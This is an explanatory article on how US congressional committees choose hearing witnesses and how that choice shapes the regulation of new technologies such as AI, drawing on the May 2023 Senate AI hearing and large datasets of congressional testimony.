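# How witness selection at legislative hearings shapes the regulation of emerging technologies

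## What legislative hearings do and why the choice of witnesses matters

A legislative hearing is a meeting, usually public, at which a committee of lawmakers hears from and questions invited outsiders. On 16 May 2023 a US Senate subcommittee held one on artificial intelligence (AI) with three witnesses: Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Christina Montgomery, the chief privacy and trust officer of IBM; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of current AI. People who testify together form a witness panel. A paired panel is one that includes at least one industry executive and at least one critic of that industry.

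The subcommittee chose these three witnesses, though many other people had something to say about AI that spring. *Hearings on the Hill*, a study by Ban, Park and You of witnesses before Congress from 1961 to 2018, treats all testimony as the product of such choices. By choosing whom to hear, committees partly decide what they will learn and what the public will see them learn.

### Committees and the path to a law

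In the US Congress, the House of Representatives and the Senate leave most of the detailed work on bills to standing committees, which include members of both parties and each take the lead on one area of policy. Members often stay on a committee for many years and come to know its subject well. The majority party's leader on the committee is the chair, and the minority party's leader is the ranking member. Committees receive far more bills than they can examine, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains, so the chair chooses which bills and issues the committee will act on. The chair also controls most invitations to testify. Many committees have subcommittees, like the one that met in May 2023, which can hold hearings but cannot send a bill to the full chamber.

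The Congressional Research Service, which gives Congress nonpartisan advice, divides hearings into four types in *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026):

- In a legislative hearing, a committee gathers information on a subject on which it may later approve a bill.
- In an oversight hearing, it reviews how the executive branch is carrying out existing policy, for instance because members think an agency is running a programme badly.
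- In an investigative hearing, it looks into alleged wrongdoing by officials or private parties. Witnesses are more likely to appear under subpoena (a legal order to attend) and to testify under oath.
- In a confirmation hearing, which only Senate committees hold, it questions people whom the president has nominated to high office.

The types of hearing overlap. The Senate titled the May 2023 hearing "Oversight of A.I.", but its subject was a private industry, and the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, introduced it as the first of a series "intended to write the rules of AI". The subcommittee had no AI bill before it that day. Political scientists call a hearing that explores a subject without a bill a non-referral hearing, and a hearing on a specific bill a referral hearing. The committee does not have to use the testimony from either kind, or to legislate.

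If a committee wants to move a bill forward, it next holds a markup, a meeting where members amend the bill and vote on it. The chair normally chooses the text, and committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority to support the result. A bill that wins this vote becomes eligible for debate on the floor (in the full chamber), but many never get there. In the House, the majority party's leaders largely decide which ones do. In the Senate, opponents can prolong debate, and ending it usually takes 60 of the 100 votes. Both chambers must then pass the same text. The president can sign or veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

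Testimony comes early in a long process. A witness may persuade every member of a committee, and the bill may still fail at a later stage, when nobody is discussing the testimony any more. A bill can also advance without any hearing. So the number of laws passed after hearings would be a poor measure of what witnesses achieve.

### How a hearing runs

Senate witnesses generally have to file a written statement at least a day before the hearing, and committee rules usually set the deadline at 24 to 72 hours ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Committees seldom limit the statement's length. Committee staff may summarise it for members and often draft the questions that members will ask.

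House committees follow much the same routine. They also require witnesses from outside government to disclose recent federal grants and contracts, to help members weigh their testimony. As described in the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015), this "truth in testimony" rule covers federal money, so a disclosure would not show, for example, that a professor had consulted for a company with an interest in the bill.

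Members usually open the hearing with remarks, and the chair introduces the witnesses in an order the committee has chosen. Davis, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, notes that a committee may arrange its witnesses so that one can respond to another's arguments. Each witness then summarises their written statement aloud, commonly in about five minutes. Most committees rarely put witnesses under oath at legislative hearings, although the Senate Judiciary Committee does so by custom and did so with Altman, Montgomery and Marcus.

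Questions follow and take up most of the hearing. House rules give each member five minutes with each witness. The Senate has no chamber-wide rule, so its committees set their own limits, and Blumenthal's subcommittee used seven-minute rounds. Members commonly alternate between the parties in order of seniority, though some committees let those who arrive first ask first. With so little time, members cut off long answers. In May 2023 the Democratic senator Chris Coons interrupted Altman's explanation of how OpenAI releases its models because Coons had only two and a half minutes left. These limits probably favour a witness who can state a position in one sentence over one whose answer depends on conditions.

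After the hearing, members can also send witnesses written questions, known as questions for the record. Four senators sent them to Altman, and his replies are in the printed volume. Senate committees must post a transcript or recording of an open hearing within 21 business days, and House committees usually publish transcripts too. Written statements tend to appear online sooner, according to the U.S. Senate's *Frequently Asked Questions about Committees*, but often without the questions and answers.

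People who are not invited to testify can still submit written material. The Senate Judiciary Committee's printed hearing record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), includes letters and papers from several groups that did not testify. One report, from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, fills more than 1,200 pages, while the entire spoken hearing fills fewer than 60. Groups left off the panel can submit as much as they like, but they cannot answer senators' questions or correct other witnesses during the hearing.

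### Why new technologies make witnesses more important

On many subjects, a committee can call the officials who already run the relevant programmes. When the Senate's health committee held a hearing on the new coronavirus in March 2020, all four witnesses came from federal health agencies, and the chair, Lamar Alexander, spent part of his opening statement on their experience with earlier epidemics. When senators held a hearing on AI in May 2023, the United States had no agency whose main job was to regulate it, and they heard from a professor and representatives of two companies.

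The senators openly admitted how much they needed the witnesses' help. Dick Durbin, the Democratic chair of the full Judiciary Committee, doubted that Congress could respond to AI quickly or "with enough expertise". John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand the technology, and then asked each witness which rules to adopt. "This is your chance, folks, to tell us how to get this right," he said. Witnesses on older subjects, such as railway safety, rarely get such an open invitation to propose rules from scratch.

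Congress once had more technical advice of its own. Under a 1972 law, it set up the Office of Technology Assessment to study the effects of new technologies. By 1995 the office had around 200 staff and a budget of $22 million, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. A new Republican majority then ended the office's funding, although Congress never repealed the 1972 law.

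Ban and colleagues compared how witness lists changed after 1995 in the committees that had relied most on in-house information and in other committees. The reliant committees had a sharp drop in technical and scientific witnesses, rather than inviting more outside scientists to make up for the loss of the office. The office's staff had connected committees with the scientific community, and without them committees were less able to find such witnesses and understand their testimony. On this evidence, outside experts do not simply replace inside ones, because a committee needs some expertise of its own to choose and use witnesses well.

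Congress has rebuilt part of this capacity. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Sargent, 2020) reports that in 2019 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, created a science and technology team and announced plans to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. In a survey for the Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress 2024* (2024), the share of senior congressional staff who were "very satisfied" with access to nonpartisan expertise inside the legislative branch rose by 20 percentage points between 2022 and 2023. Staff satisfaction is not quite the same as a committee's ability to test a technical claim. Rackey (2026), who has written on the role of committees, told House appropriators in March 2026 that committee funding had stagnated. He argued that committees needed to hire more subject experts and that more hearings alone would not solve the problem.

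Even a well-staffed committee would depend on companies for many of the facts. Marcus told the senators that outsiders did not know what data OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, its leading model at the time. "I guess Sam knows," he added, meaning Altman, who was sitting next to him. In September 2026, senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate requests for information about a breach of Hugging Face, another AI company, as ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026) reported. A committee that wants to know what happened inside a company has to ask the company, whose executives have a large stake in what lawmakers do with the answer. An academic critic can challenge an executive's reasoning but often cannot check the underlying data.

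A new technology may also arrive before any law written for it. Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator, listed statutes, lawsuits and agencies as the usual ways to protect consumers from a product, and called the statutes "nonexistent here". Montgomery disagreed in part, replying that regulators already had authority over many uses of AI and that Congress should build on them. On either view, a witness has unusual latitude, because lawmakers have little experience with existing rules that would help them judge a new proposal.

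More than three years later, the federal question was still open. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's increasingly urgent warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington". Later that month, experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that, in issuing such warnings, Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules (PBS News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). They were judging the companies' public statements in general, but testifying at a hearing gives an executive the same opportunity in front of lawmakers.

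### Agenda-setting and framing

Agenda-setting is the process that determines which problems and remedies get lawmakers' attention. The chair begins it by deciding to hold a hearing, which signals that a subject deserves the committee's time. Witnesses can then influence which parts of the subject are discussed. In May 2023, Altman suggested in his opening statement that the government might license the most powerful AI models. Graham later asked all three witnesses about licences and a new agency, and several other senators took up the idea. Late in the hearing, Blumenthal remarked that the senators had not yet dealt with national security or the danger that a few firms would dominate the market. Nobody had argued that those problems were unimportant, but the discussion had focused on other topics.

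Framing means presenting an issue so that one aspect of it, such as safety or competition with China, becomes the basis for judging it. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's ranking member, opened by asking whether AI would turn out like the printing press, which spread knowledge, or like the atom bomb. Altman said it could be "a printing press moment". Graham returned to the bomb, then turned to nuclear power and asked whether AI tools should need a licence, as nuclear plants do from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Licensing seems natural when AI is compared to a reactor but sounds like censorship when it is compared to a printing press. Here senators provided the frame and the witnesses only accepted or resisted it, so a committee's choice of witnesses is one source of framing among several.

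### Invitations, testimony and effects

A hearing's witness list records who was invited, and the transcript records what they said. Neither shows what changed because of their testimony. Judging that requires some idea of what lawmakers would have done if they had heard other people or nobody.

Altman and Marcus, for example, both supported creating a new agency, and near the end of the hearing Peter Welch, a Democratic senator, said that Congress absolutely had to create one. But Welch also mentioned that he had introduced a bill for a digital commission the year before, so their testimony may not be what persuaded him.

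Blumenthal's own proposals raise the same problem. At a hearing in September 2023, he said he could tie parts of his framework for AI legislation to specific comments by Altman and other witnesses. Ban and colleagues cite the remark as an example of testimony influencing legislation. It may well be one, but in May, before any witness had spoken, Blumenthal had already called for companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and accept liability for harm.

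Such overlaps are to be expected if committees pick witnesses with a purpose. *How Congress Gathers Information* (Ban, Park and You, 2025) calls hearings "carefully curated forums" and argues that legislators choose people whose views fit their legislative goals. When a bill resembles the testimony, the witnesses may have shaped the bill, or the committee may have invited them because they would support what it already planned. Distinguishing between these explanations requires evidence from outside the hearing, such as a sponsor's earlier bills and statements, or a comparison with committees that heard different witnesses on the same subject.

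## How a witness gets onto the panel

A witness can testify before Congress only if a committee invites them, and the chair usually signs the letter. Before that, committee staff, members of both parties and outsiders who follow the subject may all have influenced the choice of witnesses.

### From subject to invitation

The chair of a House committee generally controls its schedule and agenda, according to the Congressional Research Service, so the chair tends to choose a hearing's subject before anyone proposes a witness. At this stage the committee also decides which points it wants to communicate, and those points partly determine who would be a suitable witness.

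A hearing's title can favour one side. In April 2017 the House Financial Services Committee held a hearing on the Financial CHOICE Act, a Republican bill to undo much of the banking regulation that Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. The committee called the hearing "A Legislative Proposal to Create Hope and Opportunity for Investors, Consumers, and Entrepreneurs", which spells out the bill's acronym. Democrats called the bill the "Wrong Choice Act". The announced subject also limits what members can ask. Co-Equal's *Guide to Oversight Procedural Rules in the U.S. House of Representatives* (2023) explains that members may object to a question as irrelevant to that subject, and that the chair rules on the objection first.

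Committee staff then look for witnesses. A Congressional Research Service checklist advises Senate staff to choose them together with committee leaders, executive branch officials and "issue leaders", which presumably includes the heads of interest groups and trade associations. Members can also propose people, and the Senate Finance Committee's rules allow every member to choose witnesses.

It is hard to know how often a lobbyist's suggestion leads to an invitation, because committees publish the names of people who testify but not those staff considered and rejected. Lobbyists are close to the process, however. *Committee Hearings* (2011), a training sheet on the website of the House Rules Committee Democrats, encourages members to ask interest groups and friendly witnesses for questions to ask at hearings. It warns that opponents may then accuse a member of being "scripted by lobbyists".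 A group that drafts a member's questions is also well placed to recommend witnesses.

Staff often interview candidates before the committee invites them. The interviews help staff judge whether a person can explain the subject clearly and give them a good idea of what the person will say. The Congressional Research Service notes that committees generally try to include a range of views but may invite only people who hold a particular view.

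The two parties usually negotiate over the witness list, and each House committee divides the places in its own way. Some give the minority a third of them, according to the 2011 training sheet, and others give it one place per panel. Both methods give the minority one witness on a panel of three, but on a panel of six the first gives it two. Committees also differ on whether an official from the administration counts towards either party's share. These ratios may have changed since 2011, and many committees follow unwritten customs.

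Once the parties agree, House staff typically phone the witnesses, and the chair follows up with a formal letter. The letter gives the hearing's purpose, subject, date and place, and may limit the length of the oral statement. According to the Congressional Research Service, a House letter can also specify which aspects of the issue the witness should address. Staff often meet witnesses beforehand to answer questions and go over the procedure.

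The committee also decides which witnesses share a panel. It may put people who disagree on the same panel, partly because some observers think this produces a better debate. Government officials usually testify first, on their own panel, and cabinet secretaries generally testify alone, so their critics seldom sit beside them. House rules do not cover seating, and according to Co-Equal's guide, members have no motion to challenge the chair's arrangement.

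### The minority witness rule

If the negotiations fail, the minority can invoke clause 2(j)(1) of House Rule XI, which entitles it to call witnesses of its choice on at least one day of a hearing. More than half of the committee's minority members must ask the chair for this before the hearing ends. In recent cases they have done so in a signed letter.

The idea came from a joint committee that studied the organisation of Congress in the 1960s. In its final report in 1966, the committee observed that both sides of an issue normally had witnesses anyway, but recommended a "minimum safeguard" for the few occasions when the minority had none. Congress did not act on the proposal until the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970, and the rule took effect in the House the following year. The House Rules Committee said at the time that committees already honoured most minority requests by custom,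 and that the act would make this "a matter of right".

Minorities rarely invoke the rule. The Congressional Research Service calls it a "backstop" because in most hearings the majority consults the minority and invites its witnesses, so the formal right matters only if the majority refuses. A chair who knows that the minority can demand another day of hearings has a reason to accept its witness. Brookings' *The minority witness rule explained* (2019) illustrates this with the impeachment of President Trump in 2019, when the Democratic majority on the House Judiciary Committee agreed to hear Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom Republicans had requested, without a formal demand under the rule. The rule may have more effect than its rare use suggests, although nobody can count the witnesses whom chairs would have refused without it.

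Even when the minority invokes the rule, the chair keeps control of most other things:

- The chair sets the day and place. The schedule has to be "reasonable", but there is no fixed deadline.
- The chair decides whether the witnesses appear singly or together and whether to put them under oath.
- The committee, where the majority has the votes, judges which testimony is relevant and can limit the length of the minority's day.
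- The majority can invite more witnesses of its own. The Congressional Research Service describes this as happening on a separate, later day, while Co-Equal's guide allows for it on the minority's day as well.

The minority also cannot compel its witnesses to attend, and the committee does not have to compel them either. In practice, the rule can help the minority bring in a critic who is eager to speak, but it is of little use with a reluctant executive.

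The April 2017 hearing is a likely example of the minority gaining a witness. Hensarling, the Republican chair, released the draft bill on 19 April and scheduled the hearing for a week later. An advance memo from the House Financial Services Committee (2017) listed five witnesses, all from free-market think tanks such as the Cato Institute and the Heritage Foundation. By the day of the hearing, the panel also included Lisa Cook, an economist at Michigan State University, according to the law firm Orrick (2017). Cook was probably the Democrats' choice.

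The Democrats wanted more than one witness in six. During the hearing, they pressed Hensarling to promise further hearings before the markup scheduled for 2 May. All of the committee's Democrats also signed a letter demanding a hearing day of their own, according to ThinkAdvisor's *House Dems to Hold Hearing on Financial Choice Act* (2017). They got it two days later. Their witnesses included Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who had helped to create the federal consumer finance agency, and Rohit Chopra of the Consumer Federation of America.

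No Republicans attended the extra day, according to Mortgage Professional America's *Sen. Elizabeth Warren called the Republican Financial CHOICE Act “a 589-page insult”*. The day gave the Democrats publicity and a place in the official record, but no chance to persuade the absent Republicans. The committee then approved the bill by 34 votes to 26 and rejected all 19 Democratic amendments (FindKnowDo, 2017).

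Committees can adopt their own rules affecting the minority's right to call witnesses. On the Education and Workforce Committee and the House Administration Committee, that right can count as fulfilled once the chair has allowed the minority at least one witness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). If the Financial Services Committee had applied such a rule in 2017, Cook's appearance might have satisfied it. The full House can restrict the right further, as it did in its resolution on the 2019 impeachment inquiry, which let the ranking member propose witnesses only with the chair's agreement.

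Paragraph 4(d) of Senate Rule XXVI gives the minority almost the same right to call witnesses as in the House, but exempts the Appropriations Committee. The Congressional Research Service explains that senators seldom need this right because each has far more influence over scheduling legislation than a House member does. A chair who shuts out the minority's witnesses may find it harder to get a bill through the Senate later.

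### Subpoenas and bargaining

Most people accept an invitation, since a hearing is a good place to publicise their views. If someone declines, a committee can issue a subpoena. Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025) explains that another part of House Rule XI lets committees and subcommittees require the attendance of any witness they consider necessary. Committees seldom issue subpoenas outside investigations.

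Committees differ on who can issue a subpoena. As of early 2023, the chair of House Financial Services could act alone, the chair of House Judiciary had to consult the ranking member first, and House Armed Services needed a majority vote. At an investigative hearing, any member may move to subpoena another witness, but a majority must approve the motion, so the minority normally can't subpoena anyone without votes from the other party.

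Enforcing a subpoena is slow. If a witness ignores one from a House committee, the committee has to vote to cite them for contempt of Congress, and then the full House has to agree. The case then goes to a federal prosecutor, who may seek a fine or imprisonment. A chair who wants a hearing next month therefore has good reason to reach an agreement with the witness.

A company has room to bargain over whom it sends. These talks are usually private, so it is easier to work out what the two sides could trade than what they typically agree on. The committee may want the chief executive, who attracts press coverage and can make commitments on the company's behalf. The company may prefer to send a lawyer or a head of policy, who knows the details and attracts less coverage. In May 2023, OpenAI sent its chief executive to testify, while IBM sent someone else.

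The company can also ask for a later date, a narrower subject or a panel without its critics, and the chair can grant any of these. A committee can even replace the hearing with a less formal roundtable. But the chair has some leverage too, and can threaten a subpoena or hold the hearing without the company and let its critics speak unanswered.

### What witnesses have to disclose

The House's "truth in testimony" rule now covers more than the federal money it began with. Witnesses from outside government must file the following with their written statements:

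- a curriculum vitae;
- any federal grants or contracts, and any payments, grants or contracts from foreign governments, that relate to the hearing's subject and that the witness or an organisation they represent received in the past 36 months;
- whether the witness is a fiduciary of any organisation with an interest in the subject. A fiduciary has a legal duty to act for someone else, and the rule gives directors, officers and advisers as examples.

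The House added foreign government money to its witness disclosures in 2015 and fiduciary positions in 2021. Neither change covers private industry funding as such. A professor on the board of an AI company would have to declare the position. But if the company had only funded the professor's research, or donated to a think tank where the professor worked, the general rule would not require disclosure. Paid consulting is less clear, because not every consultant is an adviser with a fiduciary duty.

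Some committees ask witnesses to disclose more about their funding than others do. The House Armed Services Committee asks about money from defence contractors, and at a hearing on military drones a witness from the Hudson Institute, a think tank, named three companies that had funded it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee did not ask. Between 2021 and 2024, think tanks whose experts testified there received at least $20 million from the 100 largest Pentagon contractors, according to Responsible Statecraft's *How corporate, foreign influence creeps into Congress*. The magazine belongs to the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, but the figures come largely from other institutes' annual reports.

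Witnesses can also say they are testifying in a personal capacity, and then they need not disclose their employer's funding. Of 137 think-tank witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in those years, 90 said they were. A spokesman for the House Rules Committee told the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, that disclosure depends on how a committee words its invitation (POGO's *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*). The chair's letter can therefore determine whether the public learns who funds a witness's institute.

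Not everyone who testifies as an individual is hiding something. Brookings, a think tank that takes no institutional positions, requires its scholars to tell Congress that their views are their own, and it publishes a list of its donors. But the list covers the whole institution, so readers have to work out which donors have a stake in a given hearing. Axios' *First look* (2021) describes a Republican proposal that would have made witnesses list their employers' foreign government donors, even when they testify as individuals, but would not have covered corporate donors.

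Compliance has also been poor. POGO examined forms from 2016 to 2018 and found that about 10 percent of outside witnesses at House Foreign Affairs had not filed one. At House Armed Services, about 77 percent had no form online, though the committee said it had received some that it never posted. The only penalty mentioned in the 2011 training sheet is leaving the testimony out of the printed record. The Senate had no comparable rule in May 2023, so Altman, Montgomery and Marcus did not have to file a disclosure.

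### How the process can leave a view out by accident

A committee can also miss a point of view by accident, for instance by giving witnesses short notice. House committees need to announce a hearing only a week ahead, and the chair and ranking member can agree to shorten that. The written statement is often due two days before the hearing, so a witness invited on the day of the announcement would have about five days to write it. A large company with policy staff in Washington can manage this more easily than a small charity or an academic in the middle of term.

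The need to travel also affects who testifies. Under the rules for 2025 and 2026, House witnesses must appear in person, with few exceptions. Someone from outside government may testify by video only in cases of extreme hardship or other exceptional circumstances, and only if the chair considers the testimony necessary and the House majority leader approves in writing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025). Committees may reimburse expenses but do not have to. These conditions favour people who live near Washington or whose employers will pay for the trip.

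Staff under time pressure are also likely to call people they already know, especially since the Office of Technology Assessment closed. Someone who has testified before is a safer choice because staff can watch how that person handled questions at the earlier hearing.

The House Foreign Affairs figures are consistent with this habit but do not prove it. More than a third of the committee's 378 outside witnesses from 2021 to 2024 came from think tanks. Responsible Statecraft's *Some 80% of Hill 'experts' take $$ from arms makers, foreign interests* reports that 79 percent of these think tank witnesses worked for institutes that took money from large Pentagon contractors. Staff may have chosen these institutes for their opinions, or they may have called the biggest and best-known ones, which tend to have the most donors of every kind. To tell which, we would need to know how many suitable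 experts worked at institutes without such funding.

Dividing places between the parties can also shut people out. Each party has an interest in using its few places for witnesses who support its position. Neither has much reason to invite an engineer who thinks both parties have misunderstood a technology, even though the committee may need to hear from that engineer.

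## Who is invited, and what changes the mix

Finding out whom Congress usually hears from takes records of thousands of hearings. Ban, Park and You collected the names and affiliations of 755,540 witnesses who testified at 74,082 committee hearings between 1960 and 2018 for *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2022). *Hearings on the Hill*, a 2024 book by Ban and colleagues, uses a slightly revised version with 731,810 witnesses at 74,077 hearings.

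### Who testified between 1960 and 2018

The researchers sorted witnesses by their organisation. They built a list of more than a million organisations from five sources, including lobbying disclosures, the employers of political donors and the government's list of federal agencies. They assigned each organisation one of 18 types, then matched the list to the hearing records, partly by computer and partly by hand. The shares in the table exclude the roughly 3 percent of witnesses who had no recorded affiliation.

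The study uses affiliation because a committee can easily see it when picking a witness. Opinions would be more informative but are much harder to measure. Researchers often infer an organisation's politics from its campaign donations, but many organisations never donate.

| Type of witness | Example | Share of all witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Federal officials | Department of Defense | 25.0% |
| State and local government | A mayor | 10.6% |
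| Congress itself | Congressional Budget Office | 9.8% |
| Membership associations | Veterans of Foreign Wars | 9.4% |
| Corporations | Ford | 8.9% |
| Think tanks and universities | MIT | 8.5% |
| Nonprofits | Environmental Defense Fund | 7.5% |
| Trade associations | Chamber of Commerce | 6.5% |
| Labour unions | AFL-CIO | 2.3% |

Nine smaller types, such as farm groups, lawyers and religious bodies, made up the rest. Private citizens who represented no organisation were less than 3 percent of witnesses.

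The mix of witnesses differs a lot between committees. Federal officials dominate the witness lists of the House committees on Armed Services, Foreign Affairs and Veterans' Affairs. Business witnesses are more common at Agriculture, Banking, Small Business, and Energy and Commerce. Who testifies about a new technology may therefore depend on which committee takes it up, even before a chair makes any deliberate choice.

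Congress also hears far fewer witnesses than it used to. House committees peaked at 29,665 witnesses in the Congress that began in 1977, and the Senate peaked at 17,027 a few years earlier. The numbers have since fallen to about a fifth of those peaks. Ban and colleagues suggest possible causes: a 1995 reform cut the number of subcommittees, party leaders took power from committee chairs, and members now spend more time raising money. The final years of the data exaggerate the fall a little, because Congress had not yet published every hearing from 2017 and 2018.

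Researchers' share of witnesses rose gradually over these decades, while the shares of membership associations and local governments fell. There are now fewer places overall, so a group that might once have been the fifteenth witness on a subject may now not be invited.

### Measuring the variety of witnesses

To measure how varied the witnesses at a hearing are, Ban and colleagues adapt an index that economists use for the concentration of markets. They take each type's share of the witnesses, square it, add up the squares and subtract the total from one:

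type diversity = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₁₈²)

Each p is the share of witnesses who belong to one of the 18 types. The result is the probability that two witnesses drawn at random belong to different types, if the same person can be drawn twice.

The May 2023 panel of Altman, Montgomery and Marcus had two executives and one academic, so corporations had a share of 2/3 and researchers a share of 1/3. The squares of these shares are 4/9 and 1/9, so type diversity is 1 − 5/9, or 0.44. If a panel has only four executives, corporations have a share of 1 and type diversity is 0.

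The highest possible type diversity score rises with the number of witnesses, from 0.67 for three to 0.90 for ten, so comparisons work best between panels of similar size. House legislative hearings in the study averaged 9.8 witnesses and a type diversity score of 0.54.

Type diversity measures witnesses' affiliations, not their opinions. The dataset treats think tanks and universities as one type, so the April 2017 panel on the Financial CHOICE Act would score 0, although it probably included witnesses from both sides. A panel of a company, its trade association and a think tank the company funds would score 0.67, even if all three made the same argument.

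### What each type of witness tells a committee

A witness's affiliation is still useful to know because different types of witness tend to provide different kinds of information. Ban and colleagues focus on analytical information, meaning testable statements about a policy's causes or effects. For example, a claim that a rule would raise costs by 10% is analytical, even if it is wrong. A parent's account of what happened to their child is not analytical, but it helps politicians understand the people they represent. A committee that has to draft a technical rule also needs analytical information.

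The researchers searched House transcripts from 1997 to 2016 for 134 word stems and symbols that often go with analytical statements, such as "cost", "data", "risk" and the percent sign. They then calculated what proportion of each witness's words were on the list, allowing for differences between committees, issues and periods. Federal officials and researchers had the highest proportions, and private citizens and religious representatives had the lowest. Over the 1,900 or so words that the average witness spoke, a federal official would use about 32 more of the listed words than a private citizen.

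This measure is crude. To check it, two research assistants read 1,000 pairs of paragraphs from testimony and chose the more analytical one in each pair. Scores based on their choices had a correlation of 0.6 with the word counts, which is respectable but leaves plenty of room for error. According to *Supporting Information for How Are Politicians Informed?*, the study's appendix, one of the statements that scored as most analytical was this unfinished sentence from a witness: "Well, when you say higher costs, higher costs overall or higher costs". A word count also can't distinguish a true figure from a false one, which is a serious limitation when the witness has money at stake.

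In a later working paper, *Bureaucrats in Congress*, Ban, Park and You replaced the word list with a method trained on people's judgements of sample texts. They acknowledged that their list might have been incomplete, that it gave every word equal weight and that it did not account for words with more than one meaning.

In their book, Ban and colleagues also examined whether witnesses at House hearings on climate change cited scientific and academic sources. Officials and researchers cited them most often, which suggests that the earlier ranking was not just a product of the word list. The book also reports that testimony becomes less analytical as the two parties on a committee move further apart, and more analytical when more members attend and speak. So the same professor may be more useful to one committee than to another.

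The average witness says about 29 fewer words for each additional witness at a hearing. A chair who adds witnesses to represent more points of view therefore leaves each of them a little less time to explain anything complicated.

### Before and after a committee has a bill

At a non-referral hearing, the committee is not considering a bill. Ban and colleagues expected committees to use these hearings to learn about a subject, and so to invite people with analytical information. They argued that once there is a bill, members want to know which groups support it and want witnesses who can help them make the case for it.

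They tested this on about 31,000 legislative hearings in the House, comparing hearings on a specific bill with hearings without one. The table shows the results and those for divided government, when the president's party does not control the House. Changes are in percentage points, and a dash marks a change the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

| Type of witness | Average share per hearing | Change when there is a bill | Change under divided government |
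|---|---|---|---|
| Federal officials | 34.8% | −7.6 | −2.6 |
| Think tanks and universities | 9.3% | −1.9 | +2.2 |
| Corporations | 8.1% | −1.6 | – |
| Membership associations | 7.8% | +3.1 | – |
| Congress itself | 7.7% | +6.2 | +1.0 |
| Nonprofits | 6.7% | +0.8 | – |
| Trade associations | 5.7% | +1.9 | – |
| Labour unions | 2.2% | +0.6 | −0.4 |

Federal officials have a larger share here than in the first table, partly because this table weights every hearing equally, and when a hearing has few witnesses, most of them tend to be officials.

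Hearings on a bill have larger shares of witnesses from trade associations, unions and membership associations than hearings without one, and smaller shares of officials, researchers and corporate witnesses. They also have about two more witnesses, and their type diversity is about 0.06 higher. The number of witnesses from Congress itself is much higher too, probably because members come to speak for their own bills.

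The changes look smaller when counted in people. At a hearing with ten witnesses, a bill reduces the number of officials by about three quarters of a person and the number of corporate witnesses by less than a sixth of a person. But trade associations' share rises about a third above its usual level.

Ban and colleagues attribute the pattern to what committees want, but some of it could come from groups seeking invitations. A union has more reason to ask for one when a specific bill threatens its members' jobs. The data record only who testified, not who asked to, so they cannot show how much of the change came from the committee.

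Lawmakers usually explore a new technology before they have a bill. Companies and researchers are most prominent at this stage, while groups that represent workers or other large memberships tend to arrive later, after the committee has chosen a problem to address and a remedy.

The test may not work well for hearings on technology, however. To separate legislative hearings from oversight, the researchers set aside any hearing whose description in a public database contained words such as "oversight", "impact" or "information". The rule is meant for reviews of government agencies, but it would probably also apply to an exploratory hearing about the impact of a new technology, or one with a title like "Oversight of A.I.".

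### When the president belongs to the other party

Federal officials know more than almost anyone about how programmes work in practice, but they work for the president. When the other party controls the House, a chair who invites them gives the president's side a platform. Ban and colleagues compared periods of unified and divided government under the same presidents and found that officials' share of witnesses was 2.6 percentage points lower when government was divided. Researchers' share rose by about 2 points, more than a fifth of its usual level, and the share of witnesses from Congress itself rose by about 1 point. The number of witnesses and the variety of witness types did not clearly change.

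The researchers also counted how often the president mentioned each issue in State of the Union speeches. On issues the president seldom mentioned, officials made up about the same share of witnesses under unified and divided government. On the president's priorities, House committees invited noticeably more officials when the same party held the House and the White House. This supports the partisan explanation, since a chair from the opposing party has the most reason to avoid inviting officials to hearings on those priorities.

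Officials who do testify under divided government also give committees significantly less analytical information, at both legislative and oversight hearings, according to *Bureaucrats in Congress* by Ban and colleagues. Other witnesses showed no such drop, so a general decline in the quality of hearings is unlikely to be the reason. The researchers had expected political appointees to hold back more than career civil servants, but found no significant difference.

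A committee that replaces officials with professors may lose practical expertise, because professors rarely know as much as agency officials about how a rule would work in practice. This loss is probably smaller for a technology that no agency regulates, since the committee has fewer relevant officials to invite.

### What happened after Congress closed its technology office

Ban and colleagues studied the 1995 closure of the Office of Technology Assessment using the fact that some committees had relied on the office far more than others. Between 1990 and 1995, the House Small Business Committee requested only one report from it, while the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space and Technology Committee requested 55.

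The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, with the two heavy users as the treated group and the other House committees as the comparison group. They measured the gap between the two groups' shares of witnesses from think tanks and universities in 1987–88, and then how that gap changed in each of the next six Congresses, three before the closure and three after. If the two shares would otherwise have changed by the same amount, any change in the gap after 1995 is an estimate of the effect of losing the office.

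Before 1995 the gap hardly changed, which makes the assumption of a common path more believable. Afterwards the heavy users' share of research witnesses fell relative to the other committees:

- by 4.6 percentage points in 1995–96;
- by 1.7 points in 1997–98;
- by 3.7 points in 1999–2000.

Research witnesses averaged 7.3 percent of the total before the reform, so even the smallest of these falls cut their share by about 24 percent. The heavy users also heard about two fewer witnesses of all kinds per hearing in 1995–96, relative to the other committees, but that difference was no longer clear in later years.

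The main weakness is that the treated group contains only two committees, so anything else that changed at those two in 1995 would look like an effect of the closure. For example, the new Republican majority gave both committees new chairs, who may have wanted to cover other subjects and had less interest in academic advice. The usual statistical methods also tend to overstate certainty when so few units receive the treatment, so the small margins of error around these estimates may be understated.

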